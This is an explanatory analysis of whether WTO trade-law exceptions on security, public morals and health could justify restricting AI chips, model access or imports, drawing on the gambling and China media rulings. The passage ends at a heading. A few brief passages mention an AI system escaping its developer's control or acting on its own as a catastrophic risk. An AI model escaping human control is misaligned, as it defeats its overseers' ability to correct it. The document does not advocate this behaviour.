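# Can trade law's security and public morals exceptions justify restrictions on dangerous AI?

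## What is a trade law exception, and why would a restriction on AI need one?

The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members account for most of world trade, administers the main treaties on international trade. A trade law exception is a clause in one of those treaties that excuses a measure that would otherwise break the treaty's rules. Governments rely on these exceptions when they keep out unsafe goods or stop the sale of weapons. A government that restricts artificial intelligence (AI) because it fears a catastrophe would often need one too, since limiting who may buy a chip or use a model also limits trade.

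The oldest of these treaties is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 governments negotiated in 1947 and which covers goods. During the Uruguay Round of talks, from 1986 to 1994, governments kept most of its text and added the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) and the TRIPS Agreement on intellectual property. The WTO opened on 1 January 1995. The introduction to the WTO's booklet edition of the treaty, *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, sets out GATT's core principles. A member must give all members the best treatment it gives any one of them, keep its tariffs within the limits it has promised, treat imports no worse than domestic goods once they are inside the country, and avoid protective barriers other than tariffs.

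AI depends on trade more than most technologies do. The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that the AI chip market was worth 61.5 billion dollars in 2023, and notes that a few economies supply many of the goods and services behind AI. When one of those economies restricts supply, buyers elsewhere have few other suppliers, and their governments have a reason to complain.

### How a case runs

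Only WTO members can bring or defend a dispute. The US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration tells American exporters that they "must work through their own governments". A chip maker that loses foreign customers to an export licence therefore cannot bring a claim itself, and neither can a developer whose model a foreign government bans. The complaining member does not have to show that the measure hurt it. In the long fight over the European Union's banana rules, for example, the United States complained although it exported no bananas to the EU, according to a 2015 WTO brochure. By the same reasoning, a member with no chip industry and no pending orders could challenge an AI restriction.

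A case begins with consultations between the two governments, and about half of the disputes in the WTO's first twenty years ended there. If the talks fail, the complainant can request a panel, a tribunal of three people (rarely five) who decide that one case. The defendant can block the first request, but at the second the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit, must set up the panel unless every member agrees not to. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that Brazil made its first request on 24 November 2026, after consultations on 25 September failed to settle the dispute, and that the United States objected.

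WTO tribunals cannot strike down national laws. A member that loses a case usually gets between eight and fifteen months to comply. If it does not, the complainant can ask for permission to retaliate with trade restrictions of equivalent value. A government convinced that its restriction prevents a catastrophe could therefore lose the case, keep the restriction and accept the retaliation. An exception would give it the right to keep the restriction without facing retaliation.

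The Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal tribunal, has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments to it. At the same November meeting, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies. The United States refused again, saying the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to. A member that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to a tribunal with nobody on it, and the panel's report then has no binding force. The EU describes this as the loss of guaranteed access to binding, two-tier dispute settlement in *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Some members have agreed among themselves to use arbitration for appeals instead.

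In a panel case, the complainant must first show that the measure breaks a rule. If it succeeds, the defendant can plead an exception and must prove that the measure meets its conditions. The usual authority for this is the WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Wool Shirts* (1997), a ruling on an American limit on shirts from India. The Appellate Body reasoned that no court could work if a bare assertion counted as proof, so whoever asserts a claim or a defence must support it with evidence. Once one side has produced enough evidence to raise a presumption in its favour, the other side fails unless it rebuts that presumption.

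The Appellate Body described Article XX, the GATT's list of general exceptions, as "in the nature of affirmative defences", which the defendant must establish. This was an aside, because the American limit rested on a special safeguard for textiles, not on Article XX. But the rule was already old. The WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions*, a digest of practice under the GATT, traces it to panel reports of 1984 and 1989. METI's *Justifiable Reasons*, a guide from Japan's trade ministry, derives it from the fact that the defendant benefits from the exception. A defendant may also deny any breach and plead an exception in case the panel finds one. A GATT panel accepted this in a 1991 dispute over tuna, although governments never adopted its report.

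This order of proof matters a lot for AI. A complainant can usually prove that a licence or a ban restricts trade just by producing the law, but the defendant has to prove claims about a disaster that has not happened. If the evidence is insufficient, the party with the burden of proof loses.

### The words of the exceptions

Article XX lists ten kinds of measure that members may take despite the rest of the GATT. Two bear directly on AI: those "necessary to protect public morals", in paragraph (a), and those "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", in paragraph (b). Whether a measure is "necessary" depends on its aim, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative would achieve the same aim.

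An opening clause, known as the chapeau (French for "hat"), governs all ten exceptions. A member's measure may not involve "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries that share the same conditions, and it may not be a trade restriction in disguise. Tribunals consider the chapeau only after finding that the measure fits one of the paragraphs. The drafters added it in London in 1946, when the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg complained that governments often misused health rules to protect their own producers. In Geneva the following year, the drafters removed from paragraph (b) a condition that the importing country have corresponding safeguards at home, because it would have been hard to implement and they thought the chapeau protected exporters well enough against abuse. So a government that bans a foreign AI model while an equally dangerous domestic one stays on sale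 would probably find the chapeau the hardest part to satisfy.

Article XXI, the security exception, has no chapeau. Paragraph (a) allows a member to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) allows any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", so long as the action falls under one of three headings:

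- fissionable materials, or the materials from which they come;
- traffic in arms, and traffic in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment;
- action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Paragraph (c) covers obligations under the United Nations Charter for keeping the peace. The words "it considers" do not appear in Article XX, and governments have argued for decades about how much discretion those words give a government that invokes them.

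A government relying on the general exceptions must prove that its measure is necessary and even-handed. It gets more deference under the security exception, but only in the circumstances that exception lists.

Governments that invoke the general exceptions in a dispute have rarely met the burden of proof. *WTO General Exceptions* (Rangel, 2022), a paper for the American advocacy group Public Citizen, counts 48 attempts to use them and two successes. Public Citizen is a critic of these rules, and its count leaves out measures that nobody challenged, which may be where the exceptions matter most. Meanwhile, the WTO's annual report for 2026, as summarised in MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026), lists growing use of national-security exceptions alongside the erosion of equal treatment among members.

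The parallel clauses for services are GATS Article XIV (general exceptions) and Article XIV bis (security). Article 73 of the TRIPS Agreement is the security clause for intellectual property. The text of the GATS, in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, follows the GATT closely but differs in places that could matter for AI.

| Subject | GATT (goods) | GATS (services) |
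|---|---|---|
| Public morals | "public morals" only | "public morals" or "public order" |
| Life and health | human, animal or plant life or health | same words |
| Compliance with other laws | examples include customs enforcement, patents and deceptive practices | examples include fraud, privacy and safety |
| Chapeau | countries where "the same conditions" prevail | countries where "like conditions" prevail |
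| Military supply | arms traffic, and other goods for a military establishment | services that provision a military establishment |
| Nuclear materials | fissionable | fissionable and fusionable |
| War or other emergency | included | same words |
| Notice | no duty in the article | member must inform the Council for Trade in Services as fully as possible |

"Public order" looks like the most promising addition, because fears about AI have more to do with keeping society functioning than with public morals. However, a footnote lets a member invoke it only against a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. A catastrophe would easily be serious enough, so the argument would centre on whether the threat was genuine. The reference to safety is limited too, because it covers only measures that enforce a law which itself complies with the GATS. The services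 text is narrower than the goods text on military matters, because it has no general heading for arms. A government that restricted a model sold to civilian customers abroad would therefore have to show that the service provisioned a military.

### Why a feared AI catastrophe fits awkwardly

A catastrophic risk is a chance, often small or hard to estimate, of harm on the scale of mass death, social collapse or human extinction. A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to cause or greatly assist large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or escape from human control. A government can test a model for a dangerous capability today, but a complainant can dispute each further step between the test result and a catastrophe. Someone has to obtain the model and misuse it, or the model has to act on its own, and then other defences have to fail.

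The phrase "human life" does not exclude deaths that an AI system helps to cause, but the danger is difficult to prove. When Thailand defended its restrictions on foreign cigarettes before a GATT panel in 1990, the panel heard an expert from the World Health Organization, and both governments in the dispute agreed that smoking was a serious danger to health. Doctors had decades of evidence that smoking killed people. There is no such record for an AI catastrophe, and the governments in a dispute might disagree about whether the danger exists at all.

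The security exception raises a different problem because of its age. In 1947 the drafters knew of one technology that could destroy cities, nuclear weapons, and they gave its raw materials their own heading. The GATS negotiators extended that heading to fusion materials in 1994. AI chips and models have no heading, so a government would have to justify restricting them under the headings for military supply or for an emergency in international relations. Both headings suggest conflict between states, so they apply much more naturally to a fear that a rival army will use AI chips than to a fear that a company's model will escape its developer's control.

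### Four example measures

Four hypothetical restrictions illustrate where these difficulties arise. In each, the government's stated reason is catastrophic risk. The rulings above concern shirts, tuna and cigarettes, so the conclusions about AI below are inferred from the treaty texts.

Measure A is an export licence for advanced AI chips, the processors on which developers train and run large models. The government of the country where the chip industry is based decides which foreign buyers may have them. Chips are goods, so the GATT applies, and the likely complainant is the government of a buyer who was refused. The chips are harmless in themselves, but the exporting government fears a model that somebody might train on them. It would therefore have to defend the restriction by pointing to a system that may not exist yet.

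Measure B requires a licence for foreign access to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Customers abroad can use the model over the internet only if the developer's government approves. Here the model already exists, so the government can show test results to a panel, but it would also have to explain why foreign users are more dangerous than domestic ones. The United States imposed controls on two frontier models in June 2026.

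Measure C bans a foreign model from the home market on safety grounds, for example because government testers found that it gives substantial help with making biological weapons. Of the four measures, this is closest to what the drafters of Article XX had in mind, a country keeping a dangerous product away from its own people. The ban is harder to justify if domestic models with similar scores are treated more leniently. It may also achieve little if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

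Measure D restricts imports from countries that do not enforce AI safety rules. It could fall on products that have nothing to do with AI, because its target is another government's policy. The importing government would argue that lax rules abroad raise the risk for everyone and that losing access to its market will persuade the other government to tighten them. To defend the measure, it would have to show a panel that this pressure is likely to work and that it applies the same standard to every country, including its allies.

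## Which trade obligations would a restriction on dangerous AI break?

Whether a restriction on AI breaks a trade rule depends partly on whether it limits trade in goods or in services. GATT covers all goods. Under GATS, a member owes market access and equal treatment with domestic suppliers only in the sectors listed in its schedule of negotiated commitments. The last column of the table matters for measures A and B, which restrict exports.

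| Obligation | What a member may not do | Scope | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-favoured-nation treatment, GATT I:1 | favour goods from or for one country over like goods from or for a member | all goods | covered |
| National treatment, GATT III:4 | treat imports worse than like domestic goods in sale or use | all goods | not covered |
| Ban on quantitative restrictions, GATT XI:1 | limit trade by bans, quotas or licences | all goods | covered |
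| Most-favoured-nation treatment, GATS II | favour one country's services or suppliers over another member's | nearly all services | barely covered |
| Market access, GATS XVI | cap the number of suppliers or the amount they supply | scheduled sectors | not covered |
| National treatment, GATS XVII | treat foreign services or suppliers worse than domestic ones | scheduled sectors | not covered |

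### Measure A: an export licence for chips

Chips are goods whatever they are used for, so GATT applies to restrictions on exporting them. Article XI:1 expressly covers export licences, and in 1988 a GATT panel applying it found that Japan had restricted trade by taking up to three months to license chip exports. A government that refuses licences for advanced chips, or issues them slowly, therefore breaches XI:1 even if it treats all countries alike. If it exempts its allies, it also breaches Article I:1, which prohibits discrimination by destination as well as by origin. China relied on both articles in its 2022 complaint about American chip controls.

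Article XI:1 does not cover duties and taxes. A member may tax chip exports heavily unless it has promised not to, as China did for most goods when it joined the WTO. The tax would be a poor safety measure, since it would stop buyers who cannot pay it and let through dangerous buyers who can. The European Parliament (2026) cited the WTO principles of non-discrimination and transparency in export restrictions in a May resolution on AI and trade. Those principles would apply to a tax as well as a licence.

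### Is a model a good or a service?

Models reach users in several forms. A robot or phone with a model inside it is a good. When a customer uses a model through an interface, the model stays on the developer's computers, which receive the customer's text and send back an answer. That looks like a service, and the GATS term for it is cross-border supply.

Downloadable weights, the trained parameters of a model, are harder to classify. The buyer keeps the file and runs it, as with a good, but the file doesn't pass through customs. If the developer mailed the same file on a disk, the disk would be a good. The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists interfaces, downloads and physical copies as ways to put a model on the market, so a single regulation covers both goods and services.

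WTO members have argued since 1998 about whether electronic transmissions are goods or services. That year they set up a work programme on electronic commerce and divided it among several bodies, including the goods and services councils. The programme never settled the question, according to Jose (2026) in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development. India and South Africa regard films, printed matter, video games, software and music as goods that have gone digital. Model weights might count as software, although frontier models were never sold in physical form. The EU has long held that electronic transmissions can be services under GATS. Other members think that any attempt to classify them will fail and invite protectionism.

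How much trade law protects an AI model depends on whether its weights are goods, a service or neither. If they are goods, GATT applies in full, with no specific commitment needed from the importing or exporting member. If they are a service, most of the protection depends on the commitments members listed in their schedules in the 1990s. If they are neither, it is hard to see which of these rules a ban would break.

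### The lapsed moratorium

In 1998, WTO members agreed not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they repeatedly renewed this e-commerce moratorium. It lapsed in March 2026, when ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, could not agree on how long to extend it. Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years, while the United States wanted an extension to the end of 2030. According to the US trade representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members had accepted the longer period, but Brazil and Türkiye blocked it. Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension. The moratorium remained lapsed after the October meeting of the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between ministerial conferences, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

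Sixty-seven members are putting into effect among themselves an Agreement on Electronic Commerce that permanently bans such duties. In a separate statement, 23 members promised not to charge each other these duties from 8 May 2026. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for accepting the deposit of the e-commerce agreement and that the EU defended her right to do so.

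The lapse changes almost nothing for measures A to D. The moratorium concerned duties, and none of the four measures is a duty. It was never enforceable in a dispute, because ministers adopted it outside the WTO agreements. Neither the moratorium nor its lapse settled the question of classification. A government does gain the freedom to charge a duty on foreign models, if it can work out what the product is, what it is worth and when it crosses the border. Jose warns that members may have given up some flexibility by joining arrangements that contain no exceptions, such as the 23-member statement or some recent deals with the United States. A signatory of the 23-member statement that wanted a punitive duty on risky models might find no safety exception in the text to rely on.

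### Measure B: a licence for foreign access

GATS has no equivalent of GATT Article XI:1. Its main obligations protect the "services and service suppliers of any other Member". When a government stops its own developer from selling access abroad, the service and the supplier are both domestic, and only the customer is foreign. Measure B would therefore probably not breach the market access or national treatment obligations, and the government might not need an exception. This is an inference from the text, because no WTO ruling deals with a limit on a member's own exports of services.

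A complainant would have to find a foreign supplier whom the licence hurts, and the best candidate is a business customer. Suppose an Indian software firm builds its product on an American model and sells it to clients in the United States. If Washington licensed the firm's Japanese rivals but refused the Indian firm, India could argue that the United States had breached most-favoured-nation treatment by favouring Japanese suppliers over Indian ones. GATS covers measures "affecting" trade in services, a word the Appellate Body read broadly in the bananas dispute. The argument works only for customers that sell services themselves, so it would not help an ordinary user or a government ministry.

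Two smaller duties could also apply. A foreign-owned developer established in the licensing country could object if its models needed a licence and similar domestic ones did not. A member must also administer its general measures reasonably, objectively and impartially in sectors listed in its schedule of commitments, so a complainant could challenge arbitrary licence refusals in those sectors.

But if the licence also covers exports of weights, and weights are goods, it breaches XI:1 as plainly as a licence for exporting chips does. So trade rules may be strictest about restrictions on the form of AI that is hardest to take back, since a developer can cut off a customer's access but cannot recall weights the customer has already downloaded.

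### Measure C: a ban on a foreign model

A dispute about measure C would probably begin with GATS, because most foreign users reach frontier models over the internet. Two rulings would decide much of the dispute.

In *US–Gambling*, Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against remote gambling. The United States had opened "other recreational services" in its schedule, and the tribunals read this entry as including gambling. Market access under Article XVI rules out certain limits, among them numerical quotas. The United States replied that its laws contained no number, only a prohibition. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this in 2005, holding that a total ban has the effect of a quota set at zero. (The United States also pleaded public morals, which is a separate part of the ruling.)

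The result is odd because it makes the rules for services stricter than those for goods. Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, point out that a tribunal would have examined a similar measure on goods under GATT Article III, where the complainant must show that imports get worse treatment. A services ban can breach Article XVI even if it applies equally to domestic firms. Many lawyers disliked the holding, and *A Gambling Paradox*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that a ban that applies regardless of the supplier's origin is not a quota. The ruling still stands, and a complainant would cite it against any government that had opened the relevant sector.

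Whether the sector is open depends on what the old wording of a country's commitment covers. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it opened "sound recording distribution services", and in *China–Publications* it argued that this meant physical products such as discs. The panel disagreed. IELP Blog's *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009) describes how the panel also looked at whether companies were already distributing recordings electronically when China made the commitment. *Trading Cultures*, a commentary on the ruling, explains that the Appellate Body upheld the finding that the commitment covers distribution over the internet. The Appellate Body added that generic terms like these can come to cover new things over time.

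That reasoning would help a foreign AI developer. *WTO*, a news report by Kanth (2026) for the Third World Network, gives China's list of the services the EU has opened to foreign suppliers. The list includes data processing, database and software implementation services, with reservations for a few EU countries. A model that takes in text and returns text could count as data processing, even though nobody had such a model in mind in 1994. The EU could reply that a model giving medical advice or designing molecules supplies a different service, which the EU may not have opened. No tribunal has considered the question.

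A government could also argue that measure C sets a quality standard rather than a quota, because the developer may sell any model that passes the safety test. *US–Gambling* weakens this defence, because the United States' ban on remote gambling counted as a zero quota even though the country allowed plenty of gambling in person. A panel would have to decide whether a model with a dangerous capability is a service in its own right or a faulty version of a permitted one. If an equally dangerous domestic model stays on sale, the ban also breaches national treatment.

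If an AI model is imported inside a product, GATT applies. A ban that covers foreign and domestic products alike would be an internal regulation under Article III:4, and a government that applied it even-handedly would have a good chance of complying with GATT.

### The TBT Agreement and the EU's AI Act

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) adds duties for technical regulations, which are mandatory rules that lay down a product's characteristics or how producers must make it. A ban can qualify as one. In a dispute over French restrictions on asbestos, the Appellate Body found that forbidding products that contain asbestos lays down a characteristic in negative form. A rule that forbids models from helping users make a pathogen has the same structure.

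Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, WTO members may not use technical regulations to treat imports worse than domestic goods, or to restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, taking account of the risks of not achieving it. The agreement has no list of exceptions like GATT Article XX. The rule itself lists national security and human health among the legitimate aims, and the complainant has to prove that the restriction is stricter than necessary. A government defending an AI ban might therefore prefer its measure to count as a technical regulation, although a complainant could still bring a separate claim under GATT.

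It is unclear whether an AI model is a product. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) lists this as an unsolved problem, along with the lack of agreed terms for AI. *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine, 2024) finds the EU's AI Act difficult to assess because WTO rules are not suited to the technology. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) tests the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation against both agreements, and finds potential for conflict with each. A conflict with GATS could arise, for example, under the holding that a ban can amount to a zero quota, because the Act bans these practices outright.

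Since that analysis, the Act's prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce those duties from August 2026, and it may order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is much closer to measure C than the prohibitions are, since it is aimed at individual powerful models. Its terms do not distinguish by nationality, but most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a complainant would probably argue that the burden falls on foreigners in practice.

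### What governments have said in WTO committees

No WTO member has brought a dispute over the EU's AI Act. China has raised it as a specific trade concern, a procedure in which members question each other's rules in committee without starting a case. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, counted 47 concerns about digital products in the TBT Committee by mid-2025, 25 of them raised since 2020. The EU was the respondent in 16, and China raised 14 of those.

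China first raised eight points about the AI Act, including that its definition of AI was too broad. The EU replied that the definition overlapped with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The final Act kept a broad definition, and China stopped asking for a change. Lachmann sees little real dialogue in this, because the EU explained its rules but adopted little of what China said.

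It may matter more that the EU did not argue in committee that the TBT Agreement does not apply to its AI Act. Governments facing earlier complaints sometimes made that argument. South Korea said that a wireless internet standard belonged under GATS, and India claimed that its telecoms rules fell outside the agreement because they served national security. The United States answered that national security is one of the aims the agreement names. Lachmann finds that governments no longer seem to make this objection, and gives the AI Act as an example. That suggests members are coming to treat AI rules as TBT matters, though the EU's silence would not bind a panel.

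These discussions can lead to litigation. Lachmann notes that 11 disputes have produced findings under the TBT Agreement, and that members had already raised each of the disputed measures as a trade concern. Most concerns do not lead to litigation, however. Members had raised 886 by late 2025, and the committee discussed 79 at its hundredth meeting in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026).

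### Measure D: imports from countries with weak AI rules

Measure D has the weakest starting position. It treats identical toys differently depending on whether they come from a country with AI safety laws, which breaches most-favoured-nation treatment under GATT I:1. An import ban also breaches XI:1. The 1991 tuna panel reasoned this way about an American embargo that depended on how foreign fleets caught their fish. It held that the embargo was an import ban rather than an internal regulation because it did not concern tuna as a product. Replacing the ban with a higher tariff would avoid XI:1, but the tariff would still discriminate between members and might exceed the government's tariff commitments.

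Extending measure D to services would trigger the GATS most-favoured-nation obligation, which applies even in sectors a member never opened. China made a related complaint in the services council in June 2026 about the EU's proposed revision of its Cybersecurity Act. Kanth reports that the proposal would let the EU identify "countries posing cybersecurity concerns" based on "non-technical risks" in 18 sectors and shut out "high-risk suppliers". China said this would breach most-favoured-nation treatment, national treatment and market access, and called it disguised protectionism. The EU can at least claim that the suppliers it excludes are the source of the danger, whereas a government applying measure D to toys or steel could not claim this about the goods it excludes.

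## How have tribunals applied the public morals clause?

A government that breaks one of these obligations can still win its case by proving an exception. Two disputes, over American gambling laws and Chinese controls on imported media, settled how tribunals handle a public morals defence. Both defendants lost, although the tribunals did not object to the moral aim in either case.

### Gambling and censorship

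The gambling dispute began in March 2003, when Antigua and Barbuda complained about American bans on remote betting. A panel started work that August, according to the Third World Network. Three federal criminal statutes blocked Antigua's betting firms: the Illegal Gambling Business Act, the Travel Act and the Wire Act. The United States denied breaching its market access commitments and invoked the public morals clause, GATS Article XIV(a), as a fallback. Antigua objected that the United States raised this defence only in the last session of the panel's second meeting with the parties, too late for a proper reply. The WTO Appellate Body, hearing its first appeal involving public morals, rejected this objection.

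The media dispute was about who could import books, newspapers, films and recordings into China. On joining the WTO in 2001, China had promised that within three years all enterprises in the country could import and export goods, apart from those on a list. Its rules nonetheless barred companies with foreign investment from importing these products. Importers of publications also had to be wholly state-owned and fit a state plan for their number and location. These importers checked foreign titles for prohibited content. China argued that cultural products could seriously harm public morals and that the check had to happen at the border, according to *WTO Rules Against Chinese Trade Restrictions on Books, DVDs, Music, and Films* by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body. The United States challenged the limits on importers but not the censorship itself.

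The exceptions in GATT Article XX apply to the GATT, but China's promise about importers was in the protocol by which it joined the WTO. The panel assumed that China could still use the public morals exception, Article XX(a), and found that the defence failed anyway. The Appellate Body thought this approach would leave China unsure what it could lawfully do next, and its report, the WTO's *China* (2009), ruled that the exception was available. China had made its promise "without prejudice" to its right to regulate trade consistently with WTO rules, and a rule about who may import a book is closely tied to regulating trade in books. A government that has made promises about AI outside the GATT and GATS would need similar wording to use their exceptions.

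### What counts as a moral aim

The gambling panel defined public morals as the "standards of right and wrong conduct" that a community or nation upholds, whether directly or through those who act for it. It defined public order, which the GATS adds as a ground, as the preservation of a society's fundamental interests, as reflected in its public policy and law. The panel read congressional reports and testimony to determine the purpose of the American statutes, and found concerns about money laundering, organised crime, fraud, underage gambling and pathological gambling. It held that such concerns fell within public morals, public order or both, and the Appellate Body agreed.

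On appeal, Antigua argued that the panel had never checked whether gambling posed the "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" that the GATS footnote on public order requires. The Appellate Body replied that the panel had included the footnote in its definition of public order and did not need to make a separate finding. That was a light check, but the parties did not dispute that fraud and underage gambling exist. A tribunal might look harder at an AI threat if the complainant denied that it existed.

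The Chinese case is a weaker precedent on this point than it first appears. The panel assumed that every kind of content on China's prohibited list could harm public morals, because the United States did not contest it. No tribunal examined whether each item on the list was a moral matter.

Even so, governments have a lot of freedom to define public morals. The American Society of International Law's commentary on the panel's ruling, *Chinese Import Restrictions on Publications and Entertainment Products*, concludes that each member defines public morals by its own social, cultural, ethical and religious values, with no common WTO standard. Tribunals do not give members the same deference on whether a measure is necessary. Rangel counted the attempts to use the general exceptions and found that, up to 2022, no member invoking GATT Article XX(a) had lost because its measure did not concern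 public morals.

### Is the measure necessary?

A panel decides for itself whether a measure is necessary. The text of a law, its legislative history and officials' statements count as evidence but do not bind the panel. The Appellate Body uses a scale it first set out in a dispute over beef sales in South Korea. The scale runs from measures that simply contribute to an aim to measures that are indispensable to it. A necessary measure does not have to be indispensable, but it must be much closer to indispensable than to simply contributing.

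To judge how necessary a measure is, a panel considers the importance of its objective, then how much the measure contributes to that objective, then its effect on trade. The panel compares the measure with alternatives only if the measure seems necessary at that point, and it considers only alternatives that the complainant has proposed.

The United States and China both easily showed that the interests they were protecting were important. The gambling panel called the American interests "vital and important in the highest degree", a phrase the Appellate Body had used about protecting people from asbestos. The panel in China's case ranked public morals among the most important values that governments pursue. Preventing mass deaths would surely rank as high, so an AI dispute is unlikely to be decided on this point.

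Contribution was easy to prove in the gambling case. The United States gave evidence connecting remote betting with money laundering, fraud, compulsive gambling and underage gambling. The panel rejected its evidence on organised crime as too vague. Because the statutes banned remote betting outright, the panel reasoned that they "must contribute" to reducing the other harms, and the Appellate Body saw no error. Once a government has proved that an activity causes harm, it therefore needs little further evidence to show that an outright ban contributes to reducing that harm.

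China had a much harder time because it had restricted who could import the material instead of banning the harmful material itself, so it had to show why the importer's identity mattered. China argued that checking content was expensive work for the public good and that it could not ask private investors to pay for it, but when the panel asked what the checks cost, China said it could not give an estimate. China also argued that companies with foreign investment might not understand Chinese values. The Appellate Body observed that such a company could employ reviewers with the same qualifications as those at a state-owned company. China had therefore failed to show that requiring state ownership helped protect public morals.

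China could not justify the state plan because it lacked evidence. It told the panel that the plan did not exist in writing. The panel still accepted that the plan could make a material contribution to protecting public morals, reasoning that the authorities could supervise a few importers more closely than many. The Appellate Body reversed this finding because no evidence before the panel showed that the plan limited the number of importers. One exhibit, a newspaper article, reported that China had 42 approved importers of publications in January 2008 but did not mention the plan.

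A government might keep its AI licensing criteria secret on security grounds under GATT Article XXI(a), but a panel would then have little evidence of what the licences achieve.

A government does not always need evidence that its measure has already worked. In a dispute over Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body accepted that some benefits take years to appear or are hard to separate from the effects of other policies. In such cases, a defendant can rely on quantitative projections, or on reasoning from hypotheses that it has tested and supported with sufficient evidence. The Appellate Body repeated this rule in the Chinese case and faulted the panel for offering neither projections nor evidence-based reasoning about the state plan. The rule suits AI restrictions better than a demand for past results, because the restrictions are meant to prevent something that has never happened.

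At the third step, the panel in the gambling case found that the total prohibition in the American statutes had a significant effect on trade, but gave this little weight because remote betting is hard to control. The panel cited the volume, speed and international reach of the transactions, the near anonymity of the customers, the ease of setting up as a supplier and the isolation in which people gamble. Several of these features also apply to using an AI model over the internet. A government defending measure C, the ban on a foreign model, could use them to explain why it needs strict controls, although no tribunal has considered the comparison.

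The effect on trade was harder to measure in the Chinese case. China showed that the number of imported newspaper and publication titles had grown from 2002 to 2006, but the panel answered that this did not show how many would have been imported without the restrictions. The panel also counted the effect on companies that wanted to import and could not. *Panel Report on China* (2009), a post on the IELP Blog, argues that counting this effect may have decided the outcome, because looking only at imports could have favoured China. The Appellate Body approved of the panel's approach. Since China had promised to let companies import, the panel had to weigh the restriction on them too.

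The more a measure restricts trade, the more carefully a government must design it so that the benefits outweigh the restriction. For measure A, the export licence for chips, this would favour a rule aimed at the few chips that matter for training large models over one that also covers ordinary processors.

### Who must propose an alternative?

The gambling panel believed that a government had to exhaust every alternative compatible with WTO rules before breaking those rules. It found that the United States had refused Antigua's invitation to negotiate, and for that reason alone it held that the bans were not necessary. The United States appealed, arguing that whether a measure is necessary depends on the measure itself, not on whether the government has held talks.

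The Appellate Body agreed, reasoning that consultations are a process with an uncertain result, so a panel cannot compare them with an existing measure. A complainant therefore could not defeat an AI restriction at this step by arguing that the government should first have tried to negotiate an international safety agreement.

The Appellate Body also settled who has to do what. The defendant does not have to list every possible alternative and rule each one out, a task the Appellate Body called impracticable and often impossible. It starts by presenting evidence on importance, contribution and restrictiveness. The complainant may then propose a specific alternative, and the defendant must show why that alternative is not "reasonably available". It can do so by proving that the alternative:

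- exists only in theory, for example because the government is not capable of carrying it out;
- imposes an undue burden, such as prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties;
- does not give the level of protection that the government has chosen.

The Appellate Body rejected consultations as an alternative to the American bans, and the panel had accepted no other alternative as comparable. The bans therefore counted as necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. This outcome was partly luck, since Antigua had complained that it had no real opportunity to answer the defence, and a complainant with more time and lawyers might have described a licensing system for foreign betting sites in detail as an alternative.

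When the United States brought a case against China, it proposed an alternative in which the Chinese government would do all the content review itself and let anyone import. Officials would still make the final decision before a product cleared customs. The panel found that this would protect public morals at least as well as the existing system, without restricting importers.

China replied that the change would require "tremendous restructuring". It would have to train reviewers and post them around the country, upgrade its electronic systems and review newspapers before they went out of date. These worries were reasonable, but China offered no figures. The Appellate Body noted that every alternative involves some change and some cost, and that this alone does not make the burden undue. Chinese officials already made the final decisions on films, audiovisual products and electronic publications.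 The law also let the government charge fees for reviewing content, and the state already paid indirectly for the importers' reviews because it owned the importers. China's defence failed at this point, and the Appellate Body did not consider the chapeau.

It added that China did not have to adopt the American proposal, only to bring its rules into line with its obligations. China also kept its right to refuse titles it found objectionable. Even so, Qin, a law professor at Wayne State University, wrote that complying would require China to restructure its censorship regime, which it was apparently not prepared to do.

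The Chinese case suggests that an AI restriction is vulnerable if a screening scheme could replace it. A complainant against measure C would probably propose that government testers examine each foreign model and admit those that pass, or that the government admit risky models only with filters that block dangerous requests. Cost would be a poor objection, because AI developers could pay for the scheme and pass the cost on to their customers. The European Communities, as the EU was then known in the WTO, noted in the Chinese case that drug companies do this with the approval procedures for their own products.

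A government could make a stronger objection to screening than China did. A reviewer can read a whole book, but a tester can only sample a model's behavior and may never enter the prompt that produces a dangerous answer. If so, screening would not provide the level of protection the government has chosen, and the ban could survive. The government would need evidence of how often tests miss dangerous capabilities, and its argument would fail if it relied on the same tests to approve domestic models.

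### The chapeau in operation

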